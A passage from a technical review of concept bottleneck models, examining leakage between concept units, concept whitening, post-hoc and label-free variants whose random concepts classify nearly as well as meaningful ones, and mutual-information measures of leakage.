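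Mahinpei and colleagues add that the label predictors built on these units made the sign of $x$ appear more important than it is, since all three signs count equally in the true rule.

### A spare unit for the missing sign

The third model had a spare unit that could encode $z$. Such a unit is meant to learn whatever the named concepts lack, so that the named units can stay pure. It has no label, so only the class loss can shape it, and the model has to be trained jointly.

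Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that the spare unit "does not consistently align with the missing concept", because its AUC for $z$ was 0.4 ± 0.4 across repeated runs. But an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the unit ranks almost every pair in the wrong order and reversing its sign gives an almost perfect detector. Training does not fix the sign of an unlabelled unit, since the label predictor can use a negative weight as easily as a positive one. One would therefore expect a well-aligned unit to increase with $z$ in some runs and decrease with it in others.

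The published figures fit this explanation. If 0.4 is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the AUC from 0.5 was

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + (0.4-0.5)^2} \approx 0.41$$

and the largest possible distance is 0.5. Five runs with AUCs of 0.91, 0.91, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09 would give 0.4 ± 0.4, and in every one of them the spare unit would have learned the missing sign well. Runs in which the unit learned nothing about $z$ would have an AUC of 0.5 and reduce the spread. Even if all the other runs were perfect, they would have to make up about two thirds of the total (or half, if rounding was as unfavourable as possible).

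The results for the named units support the same conclusion. With the spare unit present, the named units' AUC for $z$ fell from about 0.75 to 0.69, not far above the level in the model with all three concepts, and they again detected their own concepts almost perfectly. The spare unit apparently encoded much of the information about $z$ that the named units had encoded without it.

But averaging over signs also hides contamination. The spare unit's AUCs for $x$ and $y$ average 0.5, which suggests a pure unit, although the individual AUCs typically lay 0.2 to 0.3 away from 0.5. A unit that copied the class would have an AUC of 0.75 or 0.25 for all three signs, so the spare unit may have held a mixture of $z$ and the class. Only the results of the individual runs could settle this. Mahinpei and colleagues' broader conclusion holds either way, because the named units still leaked with the spare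 unit in place.

A simple remedy for the sign problem is to score a predictor by the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*, a paper on gene activity, does. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, instead train a small network to predict each concept from each unit. The network learns the direction, and it would also decode the invented scores above, for which plain AUC reaches only 0.75. Later models have continued to use spare units, usually under the name of side channels. The training method in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, randomly switches the whole channel off so that the model relies on named concepts where it can.

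### Concept whitening

If units leak because they share information, one could try to separate the information they carry. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces a layer that does this in two steps. It replaces batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each unit's output to mean 0 and variance 1.

The first step, whitening, also removes the correlations between units. Let $a$ be the list of activations for an image, $\mu$ their average over many images, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of their covariances. The layer computes

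$$\psi(a) = W(a - \mu), \qquad \text{where } W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

One way to whiten two units with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 is to keep the first, $u_1 = a_1$, and replace the second with $u_2 = (a_2 - 0.6\,a_1)/0.8$. Subtracting $0.6\,a_1$ removes the part of $a_2$ that $a_1$ predicts, and dividing by 0.8 restores the variance to 1.

The second step is a rotation. Whitened units stay uncorrelated however one turns the axes, so the layer can turn them towards the concepts. It looks for perpendicular axes $q_1, \dots, q_k$ of length 1 on which the example images of each concept have the highest average activation:

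$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} q_j^\top \psi\big(a_i^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $a_i^{(j)}$ are the activations for the $i$-th of $n_j$ example images of concept $j$. Suppose photographs of beds average 0.8 on $u_1$ and 0.6 on $u_2$. The "bed" axis then rotates to $0.8\,u_1 + 0.6\,u_2$, where these photographs average 1.0. The other axis has to be $-0.6\,u_1 + 0.8\,u_2$, where they average zero.

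Training alternates between the two goals. Most steps reduce the class loss with the rotation fixed, and every twentieth step adjusts the rotation. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main training images don't need concept labels. Chen and colleagues used cropped objects from COCO as concept examples for networks that classify photographs of places. After one extra pass through the training data, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in the four networks they tried.

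The whitening layer keeps all its axes, and the designer aligns only a handful of them with concepts, so whitened networks have many spare units. Because the rest of the network uses all the axes, the layer is not a bottleneck in the sense of Koh and colleagues.

The concepts were better separated in a whitened network, where photographs of different concepts had an average similarity of 0.05, compared with about 0.74 in an ordinary network. A similarity of 1 means that two activation lists point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues also used AUC to measure purity, comparing each axis's activations for photographs of its own concept with those for photographs of the other 79 concepts in their collection. The whitened axes generally did better than TCAV's vectors.

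Chen and colleagues' own images show that an axis can be named after a concept without measuring it. When they whitened an early layer, the images with the highest activation on the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. They reasonably present this as an insight into how a network builds up a concept, but the axis had the same name as the one in a late layer that did pick out airplanes. They also concede that complete decorrelation may be too strict, since airplanes and sky do occur together, and suggest grouping related concepts and decorrelating only the groups. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) later built relations between concepts into the method.

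### Digits below four

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening on MNIST images of the digits 1 to 6. The task was to tell whether a digit is less than 4, and the three relevant concepts were "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". Their network ended in a whitened layer with eight units. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3".

Most runs aligned only one of the two axes well. Mahinpei and colleagues report a run in which both axes had an AUC above 0.9. This run also passed Chen and colleagues' other checks, for lower correlation and similarity between concepts. Choosing the best run is reasonable here because the aim was to test whether a model that passes the checks can still leak.

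In an image network, each unit outputs a map with one value per region of the picture. The AUC check reduces this map to a single number, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the full map of one unit to a small network and trained it to recognise the three concepts. It recognised each concept with over 95 percent accuracy from any of the eight units, aligned or not, so even the map of the "is a 1" unit contained enough information to recognise a 2 or a 3. With six equally common digits, always answering "no" would give 83 percent accuracy, so the small network avoided at least 70 percent of the errors that this strategy would make.

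The first of their two reasons is that the purity check reduces each map to a summary value, while the later layers of the network can use the whole map. A map is a coarse picture of the digit, and its average can be high only for ones even if its layout differs between twos and threes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later confirmed on artificial images that whitened units are less pure as full maps than as single values. They also found that whitened units were at least as impure as those from methods trained without concept labels, and less pure than those from ordinary jointly trained bottlenecks.

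But the first reason hardly applies to the network in which Mahinpei and colleagues found the leak. They write that its final layer receives only the averaged maps, one number per unit, so the class prediction could not use the layout that the small network used. The experiment shows that the layout contains the information, which would matter in a network like those of Chen and colleagues, where more convolutional layers follow the whitened one.

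The second reason applies to single numbers as well. Whitening removes correlation, which is only the linear part of a relationship, and two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose two units take these values on four equally common kinds of image:

| First unit | Second unit | Product |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both units average zero, and so do their products, so their correlation is zero. Yet the first unit completely determines the second. Its sign could stand for one concept and its size for another. The AUC check also misses this dependence. If the second concept is present whenever the second unit is 1, the first unit ranks images with that concept highest and lowest equally often, which gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. The mutual information between the two units is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no concept.

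Mahinpei and colleagues also looked at the weights of the final layer. Ones and twos matter equally for whether a digit is below 4, but the weight was 0.874 for the "is a 1" unit and 0.056 for the "is a 2" unit. A user would conclude that the model mostly looks for ones. (The paper defines the class as $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 > 1$, which no digit can satisfy. It must mean at least 1.)

These weights are a good reason not to treat a whitened network's concept units as the reasons for its predictions, but they don't prove that information leaked between the two units. Six unaligned units also feed the final layer. If one of them responded to twos, the "is a 2" unit would add little, however pure it was. The weights also come from a single run, and another run might have given the "is a 2" unit more weight.

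### What Mahinpei and colleagues recommend

The paper first suggests using the leak to detect missing concepts. The designer trains one label predictor on soft scores and another on hard ones. If the soft scores predict the class much better, the concept list probably lacks something, and the designer should look for new concepts or change the old ones. In the three-sign task, this comparison would have revealed the problem, with an AUC of 0.999 for the soft scores against 0.875 for the true signs of $x$ and $y$.

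As with the birds, though, the lack of a gap does not rule out leakage. In the model with all three concepts, hard scores would have predicted the class almost perfectly even though every unit was impure.

The second suggestion is to minimise the mutual information between units during training, including the unaligned ones. As a model, Mahinpei and colleagues cite Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*. That paper is about editing photographs of faces. Its network compresses a face into a list of numbers and reconstructs the face from them. One part of the list is reserved for a labelled feature such as glasses, and the rest, $Z$, should contain no information about the label $Y$:

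$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, which the data fix, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. Klys and colleagues keep the second term high by training an opponent to predict the label from $Z$ and training the encoder to prevent it from succeeding. When the model edited the glasses in a photograph, a classifier detected the intended result in 99.6 percent of cases, compared with 25.0 percent for a plain version of the network. However, a version that received the labels but had no opponent reached 96.0 percent, so these figures give little indication of how much the opponent itself contributes.

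For a bottleneck, the opponent would predict the other units from each unit. Training can remove only the dependence that the opponent detects, and a linear opponent would miss the dependence in the four-row table. The method also suits only concepts that are independent in the world, as Mahinpei and colleagues say. A correct score for "black wings" contains information about "black back" because many birds have both, and penalizing this information would push the encoder towards wrong scores.

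Even zero mutual information would not guarantee one concept per unit, as they also admit. For example, two independent concepts could each be present in half of the images. One unit could encode whether exactly one of them is present, and the other unit could encode the second concept. The two units would share no information, but the first would mix both concepts. A concept label would rule this out for a named unit, but not for a spare one.

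The paper's last suggestion is to have experts refine the concepts. Its example is an invented fruit market where customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" are useless for predicting sales, because about half of each kind sells. Refining them to "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" makes the prediction perfect. The refined concepts also explain the sales better than a model based on weight and acidity alone, which would not explain why a small apple sells and a small grapefruit may not.

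No expert took part in this example, and its designers already knew the answer. With two measurements per fruit, one can plot the data and see where to split. Finding the missing concept in photographs is harder, but the soft scores give some help. In the three-sign task, an expert could collect examples with a positive $x$ and a negative $y$ that the model puts into different classes, and look for what distinguishes them. The expert would find that the sign of $z$ differs, but only if they think to check it.

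## Random concepts that classify as well as meaningful ones

Most image collections have no concept labels, and adding them by hand is expensive. Several groups have therefore built concept bottleneck models that take their concepts from other image collections, or from networks that connect images with text. These models often classify about as well as ordinary networks, but this is poor evidence that their concepts are meaningful, because a concept layer filled with random numbers can do nearly as well.

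### Concepts without hand labels

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced one such design in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). It starts from a finished network, removes the last layer, which computes the classes, and freezes the rest. The frozen part, called the backbone, turns an image $x$ into a list of $d$ activations $a(x)$. A concept layer turns these activations into $K$ concept scores, and a new label predictor turns the scores into a class:

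$$\hat c = V a(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c)$$

The matrix $V$ has one row per concept. The label predictor is usually a single linear layer, trained with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, so each class depends on only some concepts. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), repeated the original experiments. They confirmed that the conversion preserves the network's accuracy and does not require a labelled concept collection, but they did not confirm that it lets users edit the model as a whole.

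The rows of $V$ can be computed from concept images in another dataset, such as Broden, a collection of images labelled with textures and objects. The row for "striped" is then the concept activation vector that TCAV would compute from Broden's striped images.

Another way uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, and a picture of stripes gets a list similar to that of the word "stripes". If CLIP is the backbone, the word's list can serve as that concept's row of $V$. For other backbones, CLIP can label the training images. A label-free CBM (Oikarinen et al., 2023) uses CLIP to compute the similarity between each training image and each concept's name, then trains $V$ to reproduce these similarities from the backbone's activations. A language model generates the concepts by describing each class.

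*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced CLIP's similarities with Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching parts of an image. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with a confidence above 0.15. The boxes also provide extra training images, since a crop that contains only a beak is a good example of "beak".

However, for each photograph, Srivastava and colleagues run the detector only for concepts that the language model listed for that photograph's class. They label every other concept "absent", even if the photograph shows it. An encoder can therefore reduce its concept loss by recognising the class, as it can with the species-wide vote for the bird labels.

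The concept lists can also contain odd entries. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, by Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, found "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice" among a label-free model's concepts for birds. VLG-CBM drops any concept that the detector never finds, but its list still contained "a loud caw".

### Random directions in place of concepts

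Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how much the choice of concepts contributes to accuracy. They filled each row of $V$ with random numbers from a normal distribution, rescaled it to length 1 and froze it. They trained only the linear label predictor. For CIFAR-100, they used an image network from CLIP as the backbone.

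As the number of random rows grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier trained directly on the backbone's activations. Post-hoc models with concepts from Broden, a general-knowledge database or a language model did only slightly better than models with the same number of random concepts. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, the bird images and Elements, which is a dataset of artificial shapes from Nicolson and colleagues.

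Mahinpei and colleagues had seen something similar with random hyperplanes on digits, but those hyperplanes divided the space of raw pixels. Here the random directions lie in the feature space of a large trained network, whose features already largely separate the classes. The result also fits Park's experiment, in which a label-free model was about as accurate with shuffled concept labels as with real ones.

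### Recovering the features from meaningless scores

To explain this, Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that a label predictor can undo the random mixing. Suppose the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, with $m$ well below $d$. Each activation list can then be written as $a = Uz$, where $z$ has $m$ numbers and $U$ is a fixed matrix. The scores are $\hat c = VUz$. If there are at least $m$ random concepts, the matrix $VU$ almost certainly has a left inverse, written $(VU)^{\dagger}$, which recovers $z$ and therefore $a$. With $W$ as the weights of the removed last layer, the logits are

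$$W a = W\,U\,(VU)^{\dagger}\,\hat c$$

The right-hand side is a fixed matrix multiplied by the concept scores, so a linear label predictor can compute exactly the same logits as the original network.

Take a backbone with three activations, the third of which always equals the sum of the first two. The activations then vary in only two directions. The original network computes its zebra logit as $a_1 - 3a_2 + a_3$. Now replace its last layer with two random concepts and call them "striped" and "grey":

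$$\hat c_1 = 3a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3, \qquad \hat c_2 = 2a_1 + a_2 + a_3$$

Because $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$, the zebra logit equals $10\,\hat c_1 - 6\,\hat c_2$ for every possible image:

| Activations | Original logit | "Striped" | "Grey" | $10\,\hat c_1 - 6\,\hat c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 5) | 6 | 9 | 14 | 90 − 84 = 6 |
| (2, 3, 5) | −2 | 7 | 12 | 70 − 72 = −2 |

A table of contributions for the first image would show "striped" adding 90 in favour of zebra and "grey" subtracting 84. These figures correctly describe the label predictor's arithmetic, but the two names are unrelated to the image.

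Real activations don't lie exactly in a small flat subspace, so some information is lost when there are few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues had already proved a limit on this loss. Let $w$ be the weights of any linear classifier on the activations, and $\lambda_{\max}$ the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. The best linear classifier on $k$ random concepts then reproduces its output with an average squared error of

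$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k<d, \qquad E(k)=0 \quad \text{for } k\ge d$$

With 512 activations, 128 random concepts reduce this limit by a quarter and 512 reduce it to zero. The limit treats every direction as if it varied as much as the most variable one. If most of the variation is in a few directions, the actual error falls much faster, as in the zebra example with two concepts and three activations.

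Schmalwasser and colleagues go further and argue that the required number of concepts depends on the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which can be very small, as Pope and colleagues estimated it to be for images. This argument doesn't fully apply to their own experiment. Activations with a low intrinsic dimension can lie on a curved surface that extends in many directions, just as a coiled wire is one-dimensional but takes up three dimensions. Recovering the activations from the concepts may then require a nonlinear label predictor, and theirs was linear. A better explanation of their results is that the activations lie approximately in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

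Two consecutive linear layers are also equivalent to a single linear layer, regardless of how the values between them are named. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) list a "linearity problem" among the faults of recent models and write that it lets those models bypass the concept bottleneck entirely.

### Five concepts per class

The reconstruction needs many scores at once, so one remedy is to let each class use only a few. Srivastava and colleagues measure this by the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the label predictor:

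$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{w_{ij}\neq 0\}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. They propose comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to check. To reach it, they start with a penalty strong enough to remove nearly all the weights, then gradually weaken the penalty until about five weights per class are nonzero. They then delete the smallest weights to bring the average to exactly five. The random layers had between 512 and 4,096 concepts available.

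| Concept layer | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | Birds, backbone trained on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

The limit of five scores per species separates random concepts from trained ones in the first three columns, which all use a CLIP backbone. It does not in the last column, where random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 percentage points. The backbone in that column had learned to distinguish the same 200 species, so nearly any mixture of its activations is informative about them. The label predictor can also choose any five scores for each species, and there are about 290 billion ways to choose five of 512 random concepts.

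A small NEC therefore limits how much information the label predictor can combine, but it does not guarantee that a single score measures the concept it is named after. A limit of five concepts may even favour VLG-CBM for the wrong reason, because a concept whose training labels depend on the class carries more information about the class than the picture of a beak or a wing would.

The limit does make explanations more complete. Users of concept bottlenecks often see only the five largest contributions, so Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on the birds without a limit and deleted all but the five largest weights for each species. The predicted species changed for 49 percent of photographs in the label-free model, and for 81 and 98 percent in two other models that use CLIP. For VLG-CBM it changed for 0.12 percent, as expected, because training had already reduced its weights to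 five per species. For the other models, a list of the top five concepts leaves out much of what determines the prediction.

### Reading the scores as concepts

Since class accuracy says so little about the concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues examined the concept layer directly. They call it faithful if it minimises the expected concept loss on images from the task:

$$\min_V\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_C(V a(x),\, c)\big]$$

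An explanation is usually called faithful if it identifies what the prediction depends on, but this definition does not involve the label predictor. It is also lenient. If the backbone's activations contain little information about a concept, even the best possible layer will detect the concept badly but still count as faithful.

Checking this requires images with known concepts, so the paper uses Elements, where the program that draws the objects also sets their colour, shape and texture. It trains a small backbone on images with several objects. The new task has 36 classes, such as "red striped square", and each image contains one object.

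For every concept layer, they compared two label predictors. The first was trained on the layer's scores, as in any post-hoc CBM. The second applied the correct rule for deriving classes from true concepts, so it worked only if the scores represented the concepts they were named after. Guessing would be right 2.8 percent of the time.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned predictor | Correct rule |
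|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Images of a different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images labelled by DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
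| Task images labelled by Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All eight models classify almost perfectly when the learned predictor uses their concept scores. Applying the correct rule to the same scores instead gives accuracies ranging from 100 percent to near chance.

An encoder can get 85 percent of the concept answers right, as in the last row, and still misclassify many images. As with the birds, most concepts are absent from any given image. Suppose there are four shapes, three colours and three textures, which would give 36 combinations. Each object then has three of the ten concepts, so an encoder that always answers "absent" is right 70 percent of the time. At 85 percent, an encoder averages 1.5 mistakes per image. If the mistakes were independent, about 20 percent of images ($0.85^{10}$) would have none. If they are systematic, nearly every image can have at least one, and a single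 wrong texture is enough to produce the wrong class.

The second row shows the opposite case, with only 70 percent concept accuracy but 99 percent accuracy with the correct rule. That concept layer's directions nearly matched the true ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction). The problem is probably the cut-off between "present" and "absent". The layer learned it from images full of red objects, so a single red object may not reach it. If the rule picks the highest-scoring colour, it doesn't need the cut-off. Concept accuracy can therefore be misleading whether it is high or low.

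Cosine similarity does not distinguish the layers either. It was 0.02 both for the layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels and for the one trained on randomly flipped labels, which detected 98 percent of the concepts correctly.

Faithfulness in this sense is also different from the absence of leakage. The layer trained on images from the task made no concept errors, yet its learned predictor still used information beyond the concepts. On one leakage measure, where 0 means none, this model scored 0.56, higher than the 0.41 of the model trained on images of a different kind. A model that uses the correct rule cannot exploit leaked information, so it has no leakage by this measure even if its concept layer is badly wrong.

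### Concept images from elsewhere

The 21 percent comes from a layer that was 98 percent accurate on the images it learned from. Those images showed abstract patterns with the same concept names as the shapes in the task. Striped shapes produced different activations from striped patterns, even though "striped" meant the same thing for both, so the boundary learned from the patterns was in the wrong place for the shapes. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite earlier observations of such problems by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

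A designer without concept labels for the task cannot measure such an error directly. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose an indirect check based on a theorem about learning from one collection and predicting on another. Leaving out terms that they treat as constant or negligible, it states

$$\text{error on the task} \;\le\; \text{error on the concept images} + \tfrac12\,\hat d, \qquad \hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$$

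To find $\epsilon$, the designer trains a classifier to tell the activations of concept images from those of task images and measures its error rate. If the classifier does no better than chance, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\hat d$ is zero. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, $\hat d$ is 1.6.

This is a weak guarantee. With $\hat d = 1.6$, the bound allows an extra error of 0.8, when the maximum possible error is 1. A classifier can also distinguish two collections by features irrelevant to the concepts, such as the background. In practice, the check worked better than the bound suggests. Across four kinds of Elements images, the correlation between $\hat d$ and the drop in concept accuracy was above 0.9. With the bird photographs and Broden it was above 0.85, though that test involved only two collections.

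### Random and systematic label errors

Flipping a quarter of the labels at random did almost no damage, while the errors of the three labelling networks did a lot. The difference is in how the errors relate to the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a network that reports a boat whenever it detects water. Imagine 100 photographs and two labellers, each wrong about 20 of them:

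| Photographs | Number | True label | Average label, random errors | Average label, "boat" for all water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats on water | 20 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Water without boats | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Land | 60 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

An encoder cannot predict which labels a random process will flip, so with enough images its scores approach the averages. In the fourth column, boats still score above 0.5 and everything else below, so rounding always gives the right answer. In the last column, the encoder that fits the labels best is a perfect detector of water, so more training images would not help.

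This matches the experiment. The encoder trained on labels with random flips agreed with those labels only 75 percent of the time, as a perfect detector would, and with the true labels 98 percent of the time.

Schmalwasser and colleagues express the condition for harmless errors as an equation. Let $\tilde c_k(x)$ be the label that concept $k$ received and $c_k(x)$ the true one. Training on the wrong labels leads to the same concept layer as training on the true ones if, for every concept $k$ and activation $j$,

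$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_k(x)-c_k(x))\; a_j(x)\big] = 0$$

That is, the errors must be unrelated to everything the backbone measures. Random flips don't strictly meet this condition. In the table, their average error is −0.2 for boats and +0.2 for everything else, so the error is related to any activation that helps to recognise boats. The flips are harmless because they pull all scores towards the middle without moving any across 0.5.

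The paper suggests testing label errors for correlation with the backbone's activations. For all three labelling networks, many of the correlations were statistically significant, both on Elements and on 50 of the bird concepts. For random flips, hardly any were. The test shows that the networks' errors are systematic, but it is a poor way to rank the networks. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so the paper recommends Grounding DINO by this criterion. With the correct rule, the ranking was reversed, with Grounding DINO at 4 percent, CLIP at 54 percent and DINOv3 at 78 percent. The differences in average correlation between the three networks are probably too small to interpret.

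### From artificial shapes to faces and birds

Elements makes the correct rule available, but it is also an unusually hard test for the labelling networks. Grounding DINO was trained on photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failures to the geometric shapes on a white background being unlike anything in its training data. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble with others. The 4 percent figure therefore proves that a learned predictor can completely hide a failed concept layer, but it does not show how often this happens with photographs.

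Debole and colleagues provide a better basis for such an estimate. They compared the labels from three networks with existing concept labels for artificial 3D objects, celebrity faces and birds, and gave all networks the same concept names to make the comparison fair. The first figure in each cell is precision, the share of reported concepts that are present, and the second is recall, the share of present concepts that the network reported.

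| Labelling network | 3D objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The artificial objects were again the hardest to label, but the labels for photographs of faces were also poor. Only the bird labels were good enough to replace human ones.

Even that success is doubtful, because Grounding DINO matched the species lists more closely than the paid workers did, whose labels for single photographs agreed with the lists only 82 percent of the time. A detector that relies only on the picture should not be able to do this, and Srivastava and colleagues measured a precision of only 72 percent for the same detector on the birds. Debole and colleagues may have followed VLG-CBM and prompted the detector only with concepts listed for the bird's own species, which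 would explain the result because the detector could then hardly return a wrong concept. The question template they describe for LLaVA, the other network that did well on birds, also has a slot for the name of the image's class.

They then trained complete bottlenecks on these labels, with the same concepts as a CBM trained on human labels. The models predicted whether the picture contained a red pill-shaped object, the celebrity's gender, or the bird's species. They scored these class predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

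| Model | Objects: class F1 | Objects: concept AUC | Faces: class F1 | Faces: concept AUC | Birds: class F1 | Birds: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The label-free model predicted all three kinds of class about as well as the model with human labels, or better, although its concepts were far worse. On the faces, VLG-CBM had the worst concepts of the three models and still predicted gender better than the model with human labels. (An AUC below 0.5 normally means that the scores rank images in the wrong order. So many models are unlikely to have done this, and the published figures may be the area under a different curve, for which chance equals the frequency of the concept. The comparison between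 models holds either way.)

These models had at most 112 concepts. For the birds, the original label-free model used 370, VLG-CBM used 723, and LaBo used at least 2,000. The reported accuracy of all three with those lists was higher than what Debole and colleagues measured with the shorter one. Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer list carries more information about the class, whatever the concepts mean. The theorem about random concepts also predicts this.

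To test for leakage, they sorted the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class. They then trained simple classifiers on the least relevant concept, the two least relevant, and so on, once with the model's scores and once with the true labels. The leakage score is the average advantage of the model's scores over the true labels, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. On the faces, it was 0.41 for the CBM with human labels, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.92 for VLG-CBM.

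On the birds, the near-zero leakage scores of the label-free model (0.01) and VLG-CBM (0.02) are weak evidence that their concepts are clean. Every photograph of a species has the same true labels, so even a fairly short list of these labels identifies many species exactly, leaving little room for a model's concept scores to identify them better. The label-free model reached an F1 of 0.68 even though its concept scores barely matched their names, so the scores must have carried information about the species that the names do not describe.

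## Measuring the leaked information and removing it

On the bird images, the leakage score of Debole and colleagues was close to zero for a model that must have leaked. Parisini and colleagues looked for a better measure. They regard leakage as a defect because it makes a model appear interpretable when it isn't. In their example, a model diagnoses cancer using two concepts, the grade of a tumour (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread). Grade and stage are correlated, but doctors define and assess them separately. If the score for grade also contains information about stage, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the information about stage without knowing it.

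*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. The encoder can score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs. The label predictor can then use this difference to tell the animals apart, although a person sees only two high scores. If that person sets a dog's fur score to 1 to confirm that it has fur, fur then scores above tail and the model classifies the dog as a cat.

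### Two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a concept score carries more information about the class than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, two scores carry more information about each other than the two true concepts do. With $I$ for mutual information and $H$ for entropy, the total uncertainty about a variable, they define

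$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\ I(y; \hat c_i) - I(y; c_i)\big)}{H(y)}$$

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad \text{where } r(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Dividing by the entropies is meant to keep both leakage measures between 0 and 1. Negative differences count as zero, because a concept score less informative than the true concept indicates poor learning, not leakage. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over all pairs.

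In the three-sign task of Mahinpei and colleagues, for example, the class has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the true sign of $x$ removes 0.19 bits. The invented score with the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 encodes the signs of both $x$ and $z$, which together remove 0.50 bits, so its CTL is 0.31. If the score for $y$ mixes in the sign of $z$ in the same way, the two scores share one bit and have an entropy of two bits each. The true signs share no information, so the ICL is 0.5.

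In this example, neither score contains any information about the other's concept. Their ICL is high because both contain $z$, so ICL doesn't distinguish leakage between two named concepts from contamination by something else. CTL can also fail to reveal an error, because it compares only amounts of information. If a unit named after $x$ measured the sign of $z$, its CTL would be zero because the signs of $x$ and $z$ are equally informative about the class, and only its concept accuracy would reveal the error.

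### The case against concept accuracy and impurity scores

To show that accuracy may not reveal leakage, Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models that were almost equally accurate. They used a version of the three-sign task and two collections of artificial images, dSprites (small black-and-white shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects in a coloured room).

They judged each model by an intervention score, which is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives the true concepts. A score of zero means the model's predictor loses no accuracy when true concepts replace the encoder's scores.

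| Data | Model | Concepts right | Classes right | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three signs | Probabilities, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| | Logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| | Logits, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
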